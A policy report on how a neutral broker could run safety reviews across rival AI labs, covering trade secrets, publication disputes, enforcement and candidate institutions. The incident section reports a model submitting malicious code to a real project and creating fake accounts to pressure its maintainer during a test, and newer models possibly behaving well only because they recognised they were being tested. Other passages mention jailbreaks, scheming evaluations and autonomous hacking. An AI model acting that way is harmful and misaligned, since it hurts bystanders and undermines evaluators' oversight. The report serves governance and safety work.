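A broker can release a test score from an enclave without revealing much about how the lab built the model. But reviewers usually have to understand a method to review it, and the method itself may be the trade secret. Suppose Lab A penalises its model during training whenever the model's report contradicts a hidden record of what its program did. An experienced researcher who read that sentence could perhaps build a version within weeks, and wiping the broker's disks would not make the reviewer forget the method. For this reason, US courts in patent cases sometimes temporarily bar lawyers who have seen a rival's confidential technology from drafting related patents.

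Reviewers may need to see far more than the method. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss dangers that arise earlier in development, and that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. Such access would help evaluators find faults, but they would also learn the lab's secrets as thoroughly as employees do, which is riskier if they later work on a rival's material.

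Lab A could keep its method secret by running the training inside an enclave. The enclave would apply the method to a model of the broker's choice and output only that model's rate of false reports before and after training. A drop in the rate would be good evidence that the method works on that model. But the reviewers would not know why it worked, so they would have trouble predicting whether it would work on a larger model. Enclaves are also not yet practical for large-scale training.

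The broker could instead reveal the method in stages. All the reviewers would first see the results of the 400 experiments, labeled with code letters instead of descriptions. Two of them, who had accepted a longer cooling-off period, would read the method only if the results left a question that it could answer. Fewer people would then know the secret, but the other reviewers would have to rely on those two for part of the verdict.

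The broker's records could also help if Lab B released a similar method a year later and Lab A suspected a leak. Lab B would have submitted files from its own experiments at the start of the review, and the broker would have kept dated hashes of them. If those files already contained the idea, Lab B could prove that it had not copied Lab A. If they did not, Lab A would have grounds for an investigation but no proof of theft, because two labs working on the same problem often find the same answer.

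## Who decides when labs and reviewers disagree

Under the draft terms for Lab A and Lab B, someone would settle disputes over the panel's findings. But a lab may deny that a finding is true, call it trivial, object to its publication or claim to have fixed the problem already, and someone well placed to judge one of these objections may be a poor judge of another.

### Four kinds of dispute

| What they disagree about | What would settle it | Who should decide |
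|---|---|---|
| Whether the finding is true | More tests, or a closer look at the evidence | A panel of technical experts |
| How serious it is | An estimate of the danger and a limit on how much danger is acceptable | Experts for the estimate, and a body answerable to the public for the limit |
| Whether reviewers may publish it | A comparison of what readers would learn with what attackers or competitors would gain | An arbiter who can read the full passage and has no stake in it |
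| Whether the lab has fixed it | The original test, repeated with new variations | The testers who found the problem, or others with the same access |

Disputes about truth are often about whether the evidence is good enough. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) is an example. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR replied that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion, which is different from saying the risk was high. Nobody had the authority to rule between them. Anthropic planned changes to its report, and METR published both its original review and an updated one. That was enough for one lab and one reviewer, but two rival labs would probably each stick to their own reading of the evidence, so they would need a panel to decide.

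Disputes over how seriously to take a flaw are only partly technical. A lab and its reviewers might agree that a jailbreak works once in 200 attempts, but the lab may call this rare while the reviewers point out that an attacker who automates 1,000 independent attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰). Experts can calculate that chance and estimate the damage, but they have no special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept. A regulator has a better claim to set that limit, ideally before anyone knows which lab will exceed it.

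The easiest question to answer is usually whether a lab has fixed a problem. Testers should vary the original prompts when they retest, because the lab may have trained its model to refuse only those. Reviewers should also recheck a flawed argument after the lab revises it. METR assessed the changes it expected Anthropic to make and promised a further review if the published text differed in ways that affected METR's opinion.

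A lab could prolong a dispute by raising its objections one at a time. It might spend a month denying a finding, a month calling it minor and a third month claiming that it is a trade secret. The broker could prevent this by requiring the lab to raise all its objections within, say, ten working days of receiving the draft.

### The labs' promises and their private demands

In 2026 the labs and their evaluators argued mainly about publication. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that outside evaluators would have permanent access to the company's safety practices (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026). He said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. Days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". In its document of 22 September, OpenAI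 also acknowledged that confidential information and intellectual property need to be protected, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026).

Both labs privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters for a story on 13 October. The labs feared that evaluators working in their offices would take proprietary information to rivals. One of the two sources said two safeguards were under discussion: lab employees would watch the embedded teams at work, and an evaluator embedded at one lab could not work at another at the same time. Another person, familiar with the labs' past dealings with evaluators, said that information a lab considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

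Both labs wanted strict control over what evaluators published until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, according to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026). Anthropic replied that the story did not apply to all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to conclude and publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from newer evaluators until they were familiar with its models. OpenAI denied that it sought to approve reports in full. It said it usually removed confidential details and let evaluators disclose any substantial cuts.

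Much of this account comes from anonymous sources, but Anthropic confirmed in its reply that it had claimed a right to approve some reports. New reviewers are the least able to resist such a claim because they need the contract to establish themselves.

Accounts conflict on whether evaluators may publish confidential details without the lab's consent. Stan writes that a contract seen by Reuters allows it, while Radar Digital writes that certain contracts forbid it. Radar Digital's version is more plausible because it matches terms that OpenAI had already made public.

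Those terms appear in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Assessors had to submit their work "for review and approval in writing" before publishing it. OpenAI counted the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, along with anything an assessor created or discovered by using them. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality, so it could hold back a finding by calling it either wrong or secret. The position it described to Reuters a year later is narrower, covering only secret details.

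### What editorial independence has meant in practice

An investigation in August 2026 shows how much a lab can influence a report without changing its conclusions. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, examined how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Radar Digital, the investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had access to more than 1,000 logs of the agents' actions. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after the company commented on it. They said they had marked every omission relevant to their conclusions. That statement is reassuring about the facts, but readers cannot tell how much milder the report became. A broker could publish the lab's comments next to the final text.

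On 15 October, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the six evaluators could publish their conclusions without a veto. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Both can be accurate, because a lab could let reviewers publish their conclusions but require them to redact the supporting evidence.

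METR's November report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was heavily redacted. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some of the redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the basis for the redactions. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied that it could not give the committee the full report or the missing information, which was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, so they had little to argue about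 except publication, which a panel of technical experts could not have resolved by running more tests.

A reviewer who has read the full text can at least judge the cuts. METR (2025) found that Anthropic's redactions to Anthropic's pilot sabotage report were justified on balance and accurately marked. In its later pilot covering four companies, METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where it noted otherwise. Such statements help readers decide how far to trust a report, but they don't give a reviewer the power to restore a passage.

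The labs' worry about leaks is reasonable, and evaluators have taken steps to address it. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. The proposed ban on working at two labs at once would go further, but the labs would have to exempt a broker's panel, whose members need to see both labs' material. If lab employees watched the evaluators, the lab would learn which faults the evaluators suspected before they had finished looking.

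Money also affects who gives way. Reuters noted that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators, although Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that hopes to win another contract has a reason to accept a doubtful redaction.

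### How the CERT Coordination Center handles a shared flaw

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University acts as a go-between for people who find software flaws and the companies that must fix them. In October 2000 it announced that it would publish newly discovered flaws within 45 days, whether or not a fix was ready (Menke, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*, 2000), and this is still its default.

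Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in networking code that 12 router makers use. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* and CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* together set out what happens next:

1. The researcher reports the flaw and asks for help with coordination.
2. CERT/CC's staff try to verify the report and decide whether to take the case. They may turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or they lack time.
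3. They send the report to the 12 makers as soon as is practical. They may also tell other people who can help, including makers of products without the flaw and operators of critical infrastructure at risk.
4. The 45 days run from the first attempt to contact a maker, so a company gains no time by ignoring the message.
5. A maker may ask for a different date. CERT/CC will probably publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard or the core of an operating system.
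6. CERT/CC tells the makers what it plans to do, then publishes a notice. It includes statements from the makers, even if they dispute its assessment.

CERT/CC therefore sets the publication date itself, based on what is best for the community overall. It doesn't have to convince the maker that its assessment is correct before publishing, because readers can see both the assessment and the maker's objection.

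The default affects the bargaining because it determines what happens if the parties fail to agree. Suppose a fix would cost a router maker $2 million, and publishing the unfixed flaw would cost it $10 million in lost sales. If CERT/CC needed the maker's consent to publish, the maker could refuse and avoid both costs. Under the 45-day rule, the maker has to pay for the fix or lose $10 million in sales, so it has a reason to start work at once. If it wants more time, it has to ask and explain why.

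The default also prevents one slow maker from delaying the other 11. If publication had to wait for all 12, a maker that finished early would have to either withhold its fix or release it and put its competitors' customers at risk, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw and exploit it. With a common date, all the makers can release their fixes at about the same time.

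There is some evidence that publication speeds up repairs. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. But disclosure can help attackers before the fix arrives, so CERT/CC doesn't normally publish at once.

A broker for AI labs could not copy CERT/CC's 45-day rule unchanged. CERT/CC treats the person who reports a flaw as the owner of the information, free to publish it at any time, so a software company knows that the flaw may become public even if CERT/CC doesn't publish it. An evaluator inside an AI lab has usually signed a confidentiality agreement that rules this out, so the labs would have to accept the publication date in their contract with the broker before the review began.

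The broker would also need to limit what it published by default. A description of a jailbreak and its severity might be safe to publish after 45 days, but the exact prompts for getting help with a biological weapon might never be. The Forum has published no comparable procedure, although its members face the same problem whenever one jailbreak works on several companies' models. It has announced no default date for publication and no way for a lab to record that it disagrees with another member's assessment.

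### One disputed passage under three rules

Suppose the panel's draft report on Lab A's method contains this sentence: "The method fails when the model cannot see its program's output." Lab A objects that the sentence reveals the method. The reviewers reply that customers who use the model in that setting need to know that its reports may be false. Both are right, and Lab A plans to release its next model in six weeks.

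| Rule | What happens to the sentence | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A may veto it | Lab A removes it and need not convince anyone | Lab A, because the sentence stays secret while they argue |
| The evaluator has the last word | It stays unless Lab A persuades the evaluator to change it | Lab A, but only for as long as the evaluator agrees to wait |
| A neutral arbiter decides within ten working days | The arbiter keeps, removes or rewrites it | Lab A until the deadline, then whichever side the default favours |

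Under a veto, Lab A can prolong the argument for six weeks and release the model before customers learn about the fault. If the reviewers may announce that they relied on redacted evidence, as METR did in November, Lab A loses some reputation. But readers cannot tell whether the redacted sentence would have revealed a training method or an embarrassing failure. The advantage of a veto is that labs will probably show reviewers more if they know they can keep it out of print.

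If the evaluator has the last word, Lab A can no longer stall. However, the evaluator knows less than Lab A about what a rival could infer, and publication cannot be reversed. Lab A could also respond by refusing the next review. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). This shows that a lab can refuse a voluntary review, though it does not show that Anthropic objected to publication.

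An arbiter with a deadline seems the best of the three, as long as the terms specify what happens if the arbiter is late. If the sentence is left out when the deadline passes, Lab A has a reason to delay the arbiter by sending too many documents. If the sentence is published, the reviewers have a reason to be slow, and a mistake would be permanent. A better default would be to publish the practical warning without the detail: "The method does not work in some common programming settings." Customers would know to check the model's reports, and Lab B would learn much less. The arbiter could still restore the full sentence later.

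The arbiter could also ask each side to submit its preferred wording and choose one of the two without changes. Major League Baseball settles some salary disputes this way. Each side has a reason to be moderate, because the arbiter will probably reject an extreme proposal. If Lab A proposed deleting the warning, it would risk having the reviewers' full sentence published. But if neither side offered good wording, the arbiter would still have to choose one of the two.

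### What a broker could do if a lab refuses

A ruling is of little use if the losing lab can ignore it. A broker has no police powers, and nobody has yet decided what powers SAFA, the planned self-regulator, would have. But a broker could write several penalties into its terms.

The broker's easiest way to put pressure on a lab is through publication. If Lab A missed the deadline for a fix, the broker could announce that the finding was still unresolved. Customers and journalists could then press Lab A to act without learning how to exploit the fault. Publication works best when the lab depends on its reputation for safety and enough readers understand the finding.

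The broker could instead withdraw its certificate for Lab A's model. This would hurt the lab only if somebody relied on the certificate, such as an insurer or a government department that bought only certified models. Laws that require outside checks could create demand for certificates. From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). However, a broker that depends on fees from the labs it certifies would lose income each time it withdrew a certificate.

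Contract penalties do not depend on public opinion. Each lab could pay a deposit and lose part of it for missing a deadline or withholding records. But US courts generally refuse to enforce a sum meant to punish rather than compensate for a loss, and a modest sum may not deter a rich company. If releasing a model a month early earned a lab $200 million, a $5 million penalty would hardly affect its decision. If Lab A broke the agreement, it might care more about losing its right to have one of Lab B's safety claims reviewed in return. The broker would spend nothing to impose that penalty, but it would let Lab B avoid scrutiny.

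For the most serious cases, the broker could refer the lab to a regulator with legal power to demand documents or impose fines. Public office alone may not be enough. Byrne and the US congressman Greg Casar both sent Anthropic letters of request, which a company can decline. Before Byrne's exchange with the company, Casar had asked for logs of several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Casar (2026) complained in September that Anthropic had not released them and had not fully answered most of his questions.

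A regulator could read a disputed passage without making it public, which would answer some of the labs' objections about trade secrets. But labs might tell the broker less if they thought anything they said could reach the government. The terms should therefore allow referrals to the regulator only after specific events, such as a lab's refusal to fix a fault that the panel had rated critical. They should also let the broker make the referral without either lab's consent, since the lab at fault would have reason to refuse.

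## Which institutions could act as the broker

Before Labs A and B could sign the draft terms, they would have to agree on who should run the review. The most likely candidates are UK AISI, CAISI, an independent evaluator such as METR, and SAFA, if its founders launch it. The broker must be independent of both labs and know enough to judge their work. It also needs secure premises, some way to enforce its terms, and money that neither lab can cut off. Both labs must also accept the broker, which may rule out a candidate that does well on everything else.

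### UK AISI

In late 2024, UK AISI and CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and compared it with older OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In CAISI's part of the testing, o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, and the best comparison model solved 35%, according to the institutes' joint report, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024). This let OpenAI compare its unreleased model with a rival's without giving Anthropic access to it.

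The institute's technical skill has grown since then. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a simulated company network that the institute's staff built in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency. They did not plant any route into the network, so a model had to find its own. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

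Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so the true rate is probably above 78%, at least under the test's conditions. Those conditions favored the model, because its cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave it a head start.

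A broker needs the kind of access that OpenAI gave here, and it should be as open about its mistakes. But the institute has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, and it expects to test other labs' models later. For a fair comparison, it would have to either give a Claude model the same head start or correct the error and rerun the Astra models.

The British government pays for the institute, so it does not depend on fees from the labs. Its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, started in 2023 with £100 million. A government can also act on what its testers find. The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). However, in 2025 the government signed agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI on using their AI in public services,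 which gives ministers a reason to avoid a public quarrel with either.

UK AISI is not a regulator and cannot require labs to give it access to a model. British freedom-of-information law exempts information that a company supplied in confidence, so the institute can offer labs reasonable protection from disclosure. However, the US government could cut off the institute's access to US models. The export controls of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and, as written, would have shut out most of the institute's staff. A broker that could suddenly lose access to one lab's model would need a backup, such as a US partner that could finish the tests.

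### When a test reached a real person

During a UK AISI cyber test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI published its account in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* the same month.

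The institute reported that no harm resulted, and it replayed the scenario to find out why the model had attacked. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, but when the testers asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. So a mistaken belief that the maintainer was part of the test probably does not explain the attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better only because they recognised the test.

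Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and recorded that the test had run with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. Its account and the institute's are compatible on these points, but they concern different failures. The institute's replays address why the model chose to attack, which is mainly the developer's problem. The internet connection explains how the attack could reach a stranger, which is mainly a problem for whoever designed the test.

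Each organisation had a stake in the incident it was investigating. If a broker caused a similar incident while reviewing Lab A's model, the broker would have a reason to blame the model, and Lab A would have a reason to blame the test. Lab A could then challenge the verdict on its safety method by arguing that the broker was protecting itself.

US aviation had a similar problem when the NTSB belonged to the Transportation Department, whose agencies it sometimes had to criticise. Congress made the NTSB fully independent in 1975. Labs A and B could name an outside investigator in their terms before the review starts. They could also require the broker to test on a sealed network unless both labs agree otherwise in writing, and to carry insurance for any harm it causes to outsiders.

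Semafor reported in September that Anthropic had refused to submit its latest model to a British institute. The refusal came two months after the incident, but the timing alone does not prove a connection.

### CAISI and the US review system

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, under its old name, it signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that, under the company's agreement, CAISI's staff found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a model that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of that computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

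CAISI has always had less money than UK AISI. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024. According to 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, some members of the group planning SAFA think CAISI may not have the resources to test increasingly complex models. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, goes further and calls the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models by attacking them. That is probably too harsh on CAISI, given what it found in ChatGPT Agent. But if the NSA has most of the expertise, it might do much of the work for a lab that chose CAISI as its broker.

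Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, puts the NSA at the centre of cyber testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the process works:

1. National security agencies write a classified test of models' hacking abilities.
2. The NSA's director decides which models meet the classified threshold and count as "covered frontier models".
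3. The government asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, first receive them.

The federation objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. This would be a serious fault in a broker. If Lab A failed a classified test, it might not be able to see the questions or challenge the marking. The panel has eight weeks to review Lab A's method, so thirty days would also be too short.

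The order also led to a voluntary framework for reviewing certain powerful models before release, but its text is secret. The White House finished it on 1 August and showed it to selected technology companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 25 organisations from the left and right then asked for it to be published. Smaller and open-source developers had generally not seen it. Two large labs might not mind the secrecy, since they would probably know the rules. But a third lab that later wanted to use the same broker would start at a disadvantage, and the public could not judge whether a review had been fair.

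Government review may also be much less voluntary than these documents suggest. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He names no models or sources. If he is right, the US government already has more practical power than any other candidate, but labs have no published rule to consult and no outsider to appeal to when it uses it.

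CAISI would also bring its parent department's interests to a review. The Commerce Department promotes American business and administers most controls on commercial exports. A lab might worry that a frank safety report to CAISI would lead to restrictions on its sales. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to leak trade secrets, but it does not stop them from using what they learn to make policy.

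### The encryption findings

For several months from the summer of 2026, the US government acted much like a broker. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, working separately, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Both companies reported them to the government, according to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. VandeHei writes that Google was making similar progress to a lesser extent, and that all three companies told the NSA and CAISI that their progress was faster than expected. Officials could therefore see that several rivals were making similar progress, which a single lab might not have known.

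Reports of what officials did next are disputed. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei also reported a request for a pause and wrote that it was unclear whether every lab had complied. By 8 December the NSA was disputing such reports, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

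The labs' joint statement announced no pause. It cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But the labs had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, had restricted access to the findings, and were not publishing their methods. The White House promoted the statement alongside one from the Director of National Intelligence. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes this as a coordinated effort to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

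A pause might have been sensible, since VandeHei writes that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. But the NSA could not have been a neutral judge of whether to pause, because a weakness in common encryption endangers American communications and could also help the agency read foreign ones. The agency has kept flaws secret before. In 2017 somebody leaked an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows, and attackers used it in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted at least 80 NHS trusts in England.

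There is no public evidence that the NSA wanted to exploit the new weaknesses. On 2 December it urged organisations to move to encryption that does not have them, which suggests that it put defence first. Its dual role is still a problem for a broker, because a lab cannot know in advance which of the agency's two jobs will matter more. UK AISI has a similar connection, since the NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA.

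If Labs A and B chose a government broker, their terms could restrict it to the review and require it to tell both labs before passing a finding to another agency. A government might refuse these terms, or agree to them and then set them aside in an emergency.

### Independent evaluators

METR and similar groups have no national intelligence or trade interests to protect. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and became independent in 2023. It says it has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Most of its funding comes from donors, including the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme that gave it $17 million in 2024. A lab therefore cannot pressure METR by threatening to withhold a fee, but METR still needs the labs' models and records to do its work.

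Independent evaluators have used the same protocol to assess several labs. Apollo Research ran the same six kinds of test on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta for *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024). METR regularly gives different labs' models the same software tasks to estimate the length of task each model can complete half the time. Its pilot risk assessment in February and March 2026 covered four companies at once and is probably the closest any evaluator has come to the broker's job, although METR did not have to settle a dispute between them.

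Staff are a tighter limit than methods. METR now has six people inside Anthropic. The same arrangement at all six Forum members would take 36, plus more to compare the results. If labs also banned evaluators from working at two companies at once, METR could not solve the problem by sending one team to each lab in turn. A small non-profit would also struggle to protect two labs' most valuable files from a foreign intelligence service, even if every employee followed the rules.

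The pool of experts without ties to the labs is also small. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on California's frontier AI law, Ziosi and a dozen colleagues (2026) argue that the state needs to strengthen its system of evaluators and assessors. By the time the report appeared, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Such moves do not prove bias, but a lab may distrust a reviewer who could soon work for its rival. The public may distrust both the lab and the reviewer, since Olson (2026) observes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it.

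The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres to check the government's own testing. These centres are private organisations that work for government sponsors under long-term contracts. They have secure buildings and do not depend on developers' money. One candidate is a centre run by MITRE, which already protects the airlines' pooled safety data. Using such a centre would solve much of the staffing and security problem. But the centres on the federation's list already work with the defence and intelligence agencies, so two labs worried about the NSA's interests might not see much difference between them and the government's own testers.

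### SAFA

SAFA grew out of a proposal made by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 14 July 2026. He wanted a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA instead of a new federal agency, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Sam Altman and Dario Amodei published plans at about the same time. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three favoured independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role.

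The labs first sought a public–private regulator, and the White House drafted an executive order to create one. That effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected, according to 李. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

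OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* revealed that they planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. As 李 describes the plan, SAFA would:

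- support tests by third parties before a model's release
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- set qualifications for independent auditors
- decide which models are capable enough to need assessment

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members wanted it to add to the tests that CAISI already runs, but nobody had settled how the two would divide the work. For cross-lab review, SAFA's undecided role in testing is the most important gap in the plan, because if SAFA only certifies auditors, it could approve another organization as the broker but would not act as the broker itself.

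FINRA is an industry body with substantial legal backing. Most firms that trade securities with the public have to join, so expulsion can end a firm's business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves most of its rules and hears appeals. FINRA also runs an arbitration system that its members must use for many of their disputes, which is close to what Labs A and B would need.

| | FINRA | SAFA as planned | The Forum |
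|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Most US brokerage firms, by law | Undecided | Six firms that chose to join |
| Government supervisor | The SEC | None | None |
| Checks on individual firms | Inspects its members | May test models; would set standards for auditors | None |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not announced | None published |
| Disputes between members | Arbitration | Not announced | No known procedure |

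The history of FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, shows why supervision matters. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 100 heavily traded stocks on the Nasdaq exchange, where prices moved in eighths of a dollar, and found that dealers almost never quoted odd eighths for 70 of them. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. The association was supposed to police these dealers, who were its members, and the SEC censured it in 1996 for failing to do so. SAFA would have no equivalent of the SEC to notice such a failure.

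People under consideration for SAFA also have ties to other possible brokers. According to 李, its possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June, about becoming chief executive. Some of the people discussed had not been approached. Their experience would help SAFA, but if Barnes became an adviser, METR would find it awkward to review SAFA's decisions.

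Some people in the industry worry that SAFA's standards could shut out competitors, especially developers of open models, who might have little say in writing the standards. Meta and many open-model developers were not expected to face assessment at first, but could later if their models became capable enough. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create an organisation to answer public worry without solving the problem. Bill Gates has argued that self-regulation is not enough for AI, according to Stan.

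The first objection is strongest if the three founders control the standards. They could weaken it by giving smaller firms and outsiders a majority on the body that writes the standards. The complaint about new organisations is harder to answer before SAFA exists, but its founders could publish a list of penalties and accept a government supervisor.

In November, *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared proposals from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found a variety of ideas without clear rules. On 30 November Amodei suggested that Congress consider requiring independent audits and embedded evaluators. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote. If one of SAFA's founders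 believes this, SAFA may prove temporary, or a later law may put it under supervision. In early December there was no public sign that SAFA had launched.

### Could the Forum become a broker?

The Forum already has a sharing agreement, a legal framework and the trust of six firms, including Meta, which SAFA may lack, so it could begin work sooner than a new organisation. But it answers to a board of its members, so it would need to set up a separate body before it could credibly judge their work.

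That body would need a board on which outsiders held most of the seats, and members would have to pay several years in advance so that a lab could not punish a verdict by stopping its fees. It would also need technical reviewers. If it hired 15 at $500,000 each a year, including equipment, the bill would be $7.5 million, two and a half times the Forum's 2025 revenue. Six large companies could easily afford this, but they would be less happy to give up control of the board.

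The Forum would be better suited to a smaller role. It could write a standard contract for cross-lab reviews and keep a list of approved reviewers, while someone else held the material and gave the verdict.

### The candidates compared

Two labs could also split the broker's work among several institutions. For example, UK AISI could run the tests, while people from METR and universities sat on the panel that decides the verdict. No single organisation's interests would then determine the result, but each extra organisation with access to secrets would increase the risk of a leak.

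| | UK AISI | CAISI | Independent evaluators | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Good from the labs, weaker from a government that wants their business | Good from the labs, weak from US trade and security policy | Good where donors pay, though many experts have ties to labs | Weak if its founders control it |
| Expertise | Strong, especially in cyber testing | Proven but thinly spread; the NSA can help | Strong in small teams | Unknown |
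| Security | Government protection, but the July test reached a real project | Government protection and criminal penalties for leaks | Hard for a small organisation to provide | Unknown |
| Legal powers | None to demand access | Few of its own, but other agencies can restrict a lab | None beyond its contracts | None announced |
| Funding | Public money | Public money, in smaller amounts | Donations, and fees in some cases | Not announced; probably the labs |
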